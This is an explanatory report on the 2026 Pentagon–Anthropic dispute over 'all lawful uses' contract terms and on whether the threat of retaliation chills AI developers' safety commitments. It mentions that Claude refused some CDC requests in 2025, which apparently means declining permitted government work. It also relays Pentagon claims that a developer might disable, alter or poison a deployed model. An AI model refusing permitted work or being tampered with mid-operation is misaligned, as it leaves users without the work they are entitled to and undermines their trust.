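# Does the risk of political retaliation deter AI developers from making public safety commitments?

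## The question: what developers promise, and how a threat could change it

On February 24, 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, three days to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said the government would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, a procurement measure that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on national security grounds. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth ordered the designation on February 27.

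Neither side disputes those facts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). They disagree about whether the facts amount to political retaliation, meaning state action that harms a company because of what it said or stood for. The district court held in August that they do. In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed a parallel exclusion under a different statute and held that officials had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

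Other AI developers also make safety promises, and they saw how Anthropic was treated. A public safety commitment is a published promise about how a developer will build, test, restrict or withhold its models. Fear of the same treatment could lead a developer to abandon such a promise, or never to make it, even if no official has threatened that developer. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people or companies give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear punishment, even if they haven't been punished themselves. The question is whether fear of retaliation has this effect on AI developers' safety promises.

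Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Hegseth's department, the Department of Defense, buys AI for the military and made the demand. President Donald Trump ordered every other federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products as well, and the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for agencies across government, helped carry out the order. Trump restored "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense in September 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to write the new name into law, as the Associated Press reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). "The Pentagon" means the same department under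 either title.

### Two kinds of promise

A usage restriction is a contract or policy term that bars customers from using a model in certain ways. Customers who accept Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, agree not to "weaponize or integrate weapons onto drones, vehicles, or any unmanned or autonomous platforms". The current text took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Technology companies often set similar limits on who may use a product, where, or in which industries, as Chatham House pointed out in *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Restrictions that a developer refuses to give up are often called red lines.

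The Pentagon had its own version of the usage policy, with fewer restrictions than commercial customers accept. It could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the two red lines always applied. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see directly what the Pentagon did with the model, so the red lines were limits only on paper. An "all lawful uses" term removes even those limits by letting the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy says. Hegseth had ordered language to this effect into every Pentagon contract for AI services on January 9, about six weeks before the ultimatum.

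The other kind of promise is about the developer's own conduct. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. One capability Anthropic watches for is helping people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Much of its framework now concerns reporting. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." In these reports, the company describes the dangers its models pose and explains why it thinks going ahead is justified.

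The two kinds of commitment constrain different parties, so different parties would want them removed. A restriction on autonomous weapons prevents the Pentagon from doing something it may want to do, while a schedule for Risk Reports does not limit the Pentagon. The pressure on frameworks comes mostly from competition, since a company that stops to test may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic also treats the two as separate documents for separate problems, with the framework reserved for catastrophic risks.

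The government's 2026 measures followed a dispute over usage restrictions. No official demanded that Anthropic test its models less or publish less about their dangers. The episode therefore does not prove that safety frameworks are also in danger. That would require evidence that its effect spread to them.

The deterrent effect could have spread to safety frameworks in at least two ways. First, developers may have concluded that any conspicuous stand on safety attracts hostility, which would make a framework a liability simply because it is public. How reasonable that conclusion is depends largely on which court read the events correctly. If officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism, as the district court found, a company with outspoken views on AI risk has cause to worry regardless of its contract terms. If they acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term, a developer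 can avoid the same treatment by accepting the term, and its framework need not be affected. Second, and more directly, a framework may one day lead a developer to withhold a model that the Pentagon wants, which would start the same dispute over the framework that Anthropic had over usage restrictions. The officer responsible for Anthropic's framework already reviews major contracts for consistency with it.

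### Five ways to answer a threat

A developer that is threatened after making a promise can keep the promise, drop it, weaken its substance, make its wording vaguer or make it privately instead. These responses can look alike from outside the company.

Under threat, Anthropic kept some promises and let others go. It kept its two red lines, repeating on the day of the designation, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that it supported all lawful national security uses of AI apart from two exceptions. When a developer keeps a promise under threat, outsiders see the same promise as before and, if the threat was serious, a penalty. But the district court recorded that Anthropic had agreed during the negotiations to give up most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon.

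To drop a promise, a developer has to delete the clause, and anyone who still has the old text can spot the change. Anthropic keeps superseded policies online, including its *Usage Policy* (2024), which is marked as replaced. If a developer overwrites the page instead, readers need outside archives to compare the versions.

A developer weakens a promise when it commits to less on the same subject. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. A reader can tell from the two passages which promise is stronger.

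Blurring is harder to catch, because the new sentence may sound as firm as the old one. The result is a vague pledge, a promise worded so that outsiders cannot say what would break it. Version 3.4 contains both precise and vague pledges. Outsiders can check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months of the last. But Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" lowering its published safety goals merely because it has failed to reach them, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that it had not striven. A precise promise can embarrass the developer that makes it. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it then lengthened the interval to six months. If it had promised only to test "regularly", nobody could have shown that the tests were late.

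Some rewordings, however, make a promise clearer. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote its definition of a dangerous speed-up in AI research after readers noticed that the old wording had two possible meanings, and the new wording has one. We can judge a revision by whether a reader can name an act that would break the promise, and whether the new wording makes that easier or harder.

Lastly, a developer can make a private pledge, a promise given only to a customer, a regulator or staff, which the public cannot read. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree tailored restrictions with some government customers if it judges them adequate to prevent harm, but does not set out what any particular contract contains. Such restrictions may bind the customer as tightly as published ones, or more tightly. But when a restriction disappears from a developer's website, outsiders cannot tell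 whether the developer has abandoned it or moved it into a contract. The emails in which Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged draft contract language entered the court record because Anthropic sued, but most negotiations do not end in a lawsuit.

The choice among these responses affects external accountability, which is the ability of people outside a developer to learn what it promised, check whether it complied and penalize it if it did not. Outsiders cannot learn what a private pledge says, and although they can read a vague one, they cannot check compliance with it. If a developer openly weakens a promise, outsiders can still read it and check compliance, but the developer has promised less.

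The threat of retaliation also affects whether people believe a promise. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no penalty and nobody can enforce it. A costly signal is a statement or act that people believe because a sender who did not mean it would have too much to lose. Anthropic held to its red lines with a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million at stake, which is hard to explain if it did not mean them. Before 2026, a sceptic could have dismissed those red lines as cheap talk. A threat of punishment can therefore make promises rarer while making those that survive it more believable.

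### What would count as deterrence

A threat deterred developers if their promises would have been different without it. The case for deterrence would be good if promises changed after the threat, if they changed more at companies with more to lose from government retaliation, and if neither competition nor new law explained the difference.

The timing of a revision is weak evidence that a threat caused it, because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, so a threat made at almost any time that spring would have been followed closely by a revision. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that loosened the earlier commitment, took effect on February 24, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum. A rewrite that extensive takes more than a day to draft, so the ultimatum itself probably didn't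 prompt it. Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if one developer pauses for safety while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Political pressure could still have contributed, because the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions since the fall of 2025.

It is unclear when the threat began. The Pentagon made its demand in the fall, Hegseth made it general policy in January, and the district court found that the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the February ultimatum. A developer that softened its terms in December might have been responding to a customer's wishes, but one that did so in March knew that refusing could lead to being labeled a supply chain risk.

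The comparison between companies is more informative. If fear of the government drives the changes, a developer that depends on federal business should weaken its commitments more than one that does not. But direct sales are only part of a company's exposure. Hegseth also threatened to stop Pentagon suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, and Chatham House observed that such a ban would be fatal to a company that relies on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips. Nearly every large American developer is exposed in this way, which leaves few unexposed companies for comparison. Only a dozen companies have frameworks, so a change by one of them could alter the result.

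Competition and new law are rival explanations for what developers promise. Competition includes both the race to release better models and the ordinary wish to win a contract. A developer that accepts an "all lawful uses" term because the Pentagon is a valuable customer would have accepted it without any threat. Deterrence requires fear of some harm beyond losing the sale. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Where a law now requires more than Anthropic's framework covers, Anthropic addresses the requirement in a separate document. A promise missing from one document may therefore appear in another, and a developer that keeps publishing under threat may be doing so because the law requires it.

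All of this assumes that a promise once existed. A promise that a developer considered but never made is harder to detect, because there is no earlier version to compare and usually no one with a reason to mention it. A company that never had the idea would be silent too. Drafts and testimony from staff would be the best evidence, but they seldom become public. The best available substitute is to check whether exposed companies make new promises at a lower rate after the threat than their earlier record and the record of less exposed companies would suggest.

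Expressions of fear are easier to find. Trade associations for government contractors told the district court that their members worried about similar treatment without any prior findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation". Both groups were writing in a lawsuit about those actions, and neither identified a safety promise that a developer withdrew. The court's own finding doesn't show such a withdrawal either. The plaintiff in a retaliation case must show that the government's conduct would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", a hypothetical standard that can be met even if every real company has kept speaking.

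## What the US government did to Anthropic, and what it cost

In 2025 the Trump administration's pressure on AI developers was fairly mild. In July Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applied to every vendor and required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Sacks attached no penalty to the accusation.

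Government buyers, meanwhile, were pleased with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in its August ruling, and the two sides dispute very little of it. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government. Throughout this period the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's two red lines as a security risk.

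### From supplier to supply chain risk

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude on it and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction first. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

Amodei gave practical reasons for the two red lines. He argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The court described these private talks as consistently respectful.

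In public the two sides were blunter. Hegseth's January 9 memorandum required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject in an interview with the *New York Times*. Unnamed people were also describing the negotiations to reporters, and in their emails both Michael and Amodei complained about the "noise".

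Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the models were unsafe or open to tampering. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". In a public reply on February 26, Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

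At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and that every federal agency must stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk, and told the military's contractors to stop doing business with it.

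Michael then wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Also on March 4, *The Information* published an internal message in which Amodei attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI, which had announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's exclusion. The leak probably did not cause the designation, although Semafor reported that it enraged the administration and spurred officials to act. Hegseth had signed the determination the day before the article appeared, and the district court found no sign that officials had seen the message by then. The leak may have helped end the contract talks. Amodei apologized for the message on March 5. Anthropic sued four days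 later, and on March 26 the court suspended the measures under its review.

### The tools and how they work

Officials used or threatened six different measures in those ten days.

| Measure | How it works | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Ending contracts | An agency stops buying, as any customer may | Several agencies cut off Claude; the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days |
| Government-wide ban | The president tells every agency to stop using a company's products | Trump announced it on February 27 |
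| Supply chain risk designation | The defense secretary excludes a supplier from national security systems | Hegseth signed two on March 3, under different statutes |
| Contractor boycott | Companies must choose between the Pentagon and the target | Hegseth announced it on February 27 |
| Defense Production Act | The government compels a company to supply something essential to national security | Hegseth threatened it on February 24 |
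| Civil and criminal consequences | Trump named no law or charge | Trump threatened them if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out |

Nobody disputes the government's right to end a contract. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, states that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and that Anthropic had never challenged this. A developer that insists on a usage restriction always risks losing the customer. Everything else in the table goes beyond ending a contract.

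The government-wide ban quickly reached civilian agencies. Within hours the GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI service and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. The Treasury, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. These agencies had no dispute of their own with Anthropic, and several cited the president's order as their reason for acting.

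The designation is a more specialized tool, first created by Congress in 2010 out of fear of attacks on military systems through a global supply chain. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The process is fast because he need not give the supplier a hearing, as the ordinary rules for barring a contractor require. Hegseth's second designation relied on a 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately in the D.C. Circuit.

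Anthropic called such a designation "historically reserved for US adversaries". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, noted in its March *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that no other AI company, including Chinese companies, had faced an equivalent sanction. Several federal agencies ban the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the Pentagon had not named it a supply chain risk.

The contractor boycott could have done the most damage. Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of certain military systems, but gives him no power over what his contractors buy for their other work. Hegseth's post forbade contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) explained that, read literally, this would have forced Nvidia to stop selling chips to Anthropic, because Nvidia also does business with the US military. Google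 and Amazon's cloud business also work for the Pentagon, and each owns at least a tenth of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's brief.

Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the boycott, but contractors could not safely ignore it. The district court observed that the Pentagon could enforce such an order by quietly declining to sign new contracts with anyone who disobeyed, and several law firms warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Microsoft's lawyers, however, concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, a spokesperson said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the formal letter restricted Claude only in work done directly under Pentagon contracts. Michael said on a podcast that Boeing was welcome to build commercial jets with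 Anthropic's help, but that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with it, Semafor reported. Yet Hegseth never withdrew the post, and the government's lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it.

The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation. To invoke the act, the government would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security, days before it declared Claude a danger to national security. The district court took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not believe their own account of the risk. The two threats make sense together as bargaining tactics, however, because the designation punishes a developer for refusing military work and the act would prevent it from refusing. A company that could do without military customers might accept losing a contract, but it could not avoid compulsion under the act by giving up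 military work.

### The reasons the Pentagon gave

Michael's memorandum of March 2 contains the whole official case. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt the Pentagon had crossed a red line. He also warned of drift, in which the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, possibly with hidden biases or back doors.

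Any AI supplier might tamper with its product, so the argument depends on why Anthropic in particular was hostile. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages. By his account, Anthropic first insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires, then asked for an approval role in the operational decision chain. He said that in the last weeks of the talks, Anthropic used the negotiations for its own publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said, its leaders questioned the use of Claude in military systems during active operations, although the existing contract clearly permitted it.

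The Pentagon's main public objection concerned the chain of command. A senior official told Axios that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. Michael later traced this complaint to a meeting on December 4, where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The worry is understandable, since a commander would not want to have to call a software company during an operation. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a role in operational decisions, and the district court found no evidence that it sought any control beyond the usage policy. Both accounts could be accurate, because a rule against autonomous weapons gives the supplier no say over ordinary missions, but it gives the supplier a veto over the missions it covers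 if only the supplier can grant exceptions.

Anthropic's questioning of the operation amounted to less than the memorandum suggests. An unnamed Anthropic executive commented on the operation to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that using Claude was legal or right, or that Claude could do the job. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the February posts that Anthropic had no objection.

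The government's tampering argument fared worst. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every replacement before they approve it. On March 17 Michael still told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a later version, and they conceded that its technology was no riskier than other AI models of the same kind.

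That left distrust, and to justify it government lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Michael described a broader suspicion on the podcast, that Anthropic's culture and its written principles for Claude might give the model a "policy bias". The two courts differ on whether officials distrusted Anthropic for what it said or for the term it refused.

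The Pentagon had a better argument in its dependence on Claude. Claude was one of the few language models cleared for some classified systems, and contractors such as Palantir had built it into defense work so deeply that removing it could take months, according to Fortune (2026). *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of when defense leaders understood how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. A military that relies on one supplier has good reason to want a second one, or a contract the supplier cannot use against it. That would justify moving the work elsewhere, with the help Amodei had offered, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a military contractor should stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

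### What it cost

Anthropic told the district court that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and investors had raised similar concerns. Anthropic had an incentive to overestimate its losses because it was suing over them, but the government offered no competing figures.

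The actual losses to date were much smaller. The ruling describes one partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, that replaced Claude with a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. Many defense contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and some wanted to end it. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic still had its federal contracts and that its value had risen. The court gave this little weight because its own order had restored the earlier situation on March 26. The full set of measures was therefore in force for less than four weeks. The order did not cover the second designation, under the 2018 law.

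Anthropic's growth elsewhere far exceeded whatever it lost. Its annualized revenue, meaning a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a share offering, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Investors valued it at about $965 billion by then, up from the $380 billion that the Center for AI Safety had reported in March. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, considered even that a slowdown and blamed models that users disliked, a data-retention problem and stronger competition from OpenAI, without naming the Pentagon as a cause.

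The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February, so the direct cost of losing the Pentagon as a customer was trivial. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the full measures would have cost about a fifth of annualized revenue in February, but less than 5 percent at the third quarter's pace. That loss would have been serious in the spring and bearable by the fall. These rough estimates exclude the effects of a boycott by chip and cloud suppliers, which might have put the company out of business.

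Anthropic also gained from the fight, though the gains are hard to measure. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in early March. The dispute was getting heavy news coverage at the time, but demand for AI was rising anyway, and nobody has separated the effect of one from the other. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House, including the one over autonomous weapons, had improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. That matters because a few hundred researchers in the industry can choose their employer.

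Anthropic had broad support in court. OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, backed its request to put the second designation on hold. So did 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and several technology trade associations. When Anthropic filed its main brief on April 22, no outside group had appeared on the government's side. Many of Anthropic's supporters had their own reasons to fear the precedent, and their briefs did not bring in revenue, but this kind of support makes it harder for the government to isolate a company.

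The government also still wanted Anthropic's models. On April 7 the company announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials first and gave government partners access. Ten days later Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about working together on Mythos. The district court cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so the department was reportedly adopting Mythos while defending Anthropic's exclusion in court.

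On balance, Anthropic probably lost little money from the dispute through the fall of 2026, and it may even have gained. Much of that was luck and timing. A judge intervened within a month, and the company's sales were growing several times over. It also had a great deal of cash, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion. Another developer weighing a similar refusal could not count on any of this, and would have to consider the damage the measures could have done, which was far worse than the damage they did.

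### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on October 26. Companies must disclose serious risks to prospective shareholders and face legal trouble if they hide them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

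The prospectus also warns of political risks outside the Pentagon. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects the main passages. Anthropic told investors that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might continue to. It said possible consequences included investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also said it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not. Anthropic linked these risks to its views on AI safety and regulation as well as to the contract it refused.

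These warnings are limited evidence of what the government's actions cost Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them. Anthropic's lawyers devoted about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages to risks, and a company loses little by listing a risk that never materializes. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had described similar warnings on October 2, more than three weeks before the public could read the document. None of the warnings includes a probability or a dollar figure.

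Anthropic also told investors how it planned to respond to the risk. It said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. A company that had decided to avoid political conflict would be unlikely to say this in a prospectus. But the statement is about advocacy, and a developer can continue that while making fewer or weaker safety commitments about its own models.

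### A threat that kept changing

In June the government acted against Anthropic again, this time for nearly the opposite reason. Semafor reported that officials imposed export controls on one of the company's most powerful models after Anthropic dismissed White House concerns that people could get around the safeguards on its Fable 5 model.

The controls kept a key product off the market while the company prepared to sell shares. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, told investors that the government can shut it down. This episode should not count as harm Anthropic suffered because of its red lines, since the White House was complaining that the company's safeguards were too weak. A developer that drew a lesson from it would have reason to strengthen its safeguards.

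By September, officials were contradicting one another in public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". The next day Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported both remarks. Lutnick's department administers export controls, so he may have been talking about the June dispute, which was not the one Michael meant. Curi also reported that personality clashes with Amodei had made matters worse, and that Anthropic had given another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealings with the White House. If so, some of the hostility depended on who spoke for the company, and Anthropic could reduce it without changing its policies.

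Trump's own tone also varied. In September he attacked Amodei on Truth Social, calling him a "perfect little angel", according to Stanciuc. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The November remarks were about AI policy in general and did not lift the measures against Anthropic.

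Other developers therefore had little basis for predicting how Washington would treat a company that took a similar stand. The Pentagon was the most consistent part of the government. From the fall of 2025 onward it wanted no usage restrictions beyond the law, and in September 2026 it was still defending its exclusion of the one supplier that had publicly refused those terms.

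## What was punished: the public statement or the contract term

In February 2026, Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term and publicly explained why, and either act could have provoked the Pentagon. The First Amendment protects a company's public statements far more than its bargaining position, so much of the argument in court was about which act led officials to respond. The answer also matters to other developers, because a company can refuse a term without announcing it.

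### The test for retaliation

A company that accuses the government of retaliation has to prove that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government responded with something that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response, though not necessarily the only one. Even then, the government can win by showing that it would have done the same thing even if the company had not spoken, but not by showing only that it could lawfully have done so.

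Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this version of the test. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit used a similar test, which required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the government's action.

Two Supreme Court decisions shaped the argument. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships to suppress speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it extended free speech protection to government contractors but allowed the government to weigh its own needs as a customer against the contractor's right to speak.

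The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Judge Lin rejected this, relying partly on *Vullo*, and held that Anthropic was speaking on a matter of great public concern when it explained its red lines. The government did not dispute before Judge Lin that its measures would discourage an ordinary speaker. The appeals court also accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it disagreed with Judge Lin about the government's motive.

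### August: officials punished the publicity

Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that officials had punished Anthropic for taking the dispute to the public. Her best evidence was a March 2 government memorandum in which Michael cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as well as the refused term, and complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. She treated these passages as direct evidence that speech was a substantial motive.

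She interpreted the February 27 social media posts the same way. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Because the private talks had been so civil, she concluded that the word referred to public pressure. She also saw little reason to announce a punishment on social media before starting the formal process, except to make an example of the company.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's earlier conduct. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and through months of private refusals nobody there raised a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the disagreement.

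Contract talks continued until March 4. Government lawyers said officials would have stopped negotiating if they had been angry about Anthropic's speech. But Judge Lin thought the talks showed that officials could accept Anthropic's position in private, and that they would plausibly have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

Her argument that accepting the term on February 27 would not have saved Anthropic is weaker. She took the point as conceded by the government's lawyers, who had said that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever its contract allowed. But Hegseth had offered on February 24 to spare the company if it accepted the term, and what lawyers argued in the summer is poor evidence of what he would have done in February.

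Judge Lin also held that *Umbehr* did not give the government extra latitude as a customer, because a customer can end a contract but has no need to organize a boycott. She wrote that a public example works by deterring others, and that the audience here was presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors". This finding is about what officials intended and doesn't show whether the other companies were deterred.

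Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that Judge Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

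### September: officials punished the refusal

The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh quoted the passage in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

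Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. Officials acted only after Anthropic gave its final refusal, and they did so the next day.

The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. It noted that in the same post he demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and called Anthropic's behavior a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

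Judges Katsas and Lin were partly answering different questions. Katsas asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for its general advocacy, and its years of advocacy without punishment are good evidence that they had not. Lin asked whether they had punished it for publicizing this particular dispute, which had been in the news for only a few weeks. Amodei's statement of February 26 publicly criticized the Pentagon's demand and was also the company's final answer to it. Lin treated the statement mainly as speech and Katsas treated it as a refusal, so its timing supports either ruling.

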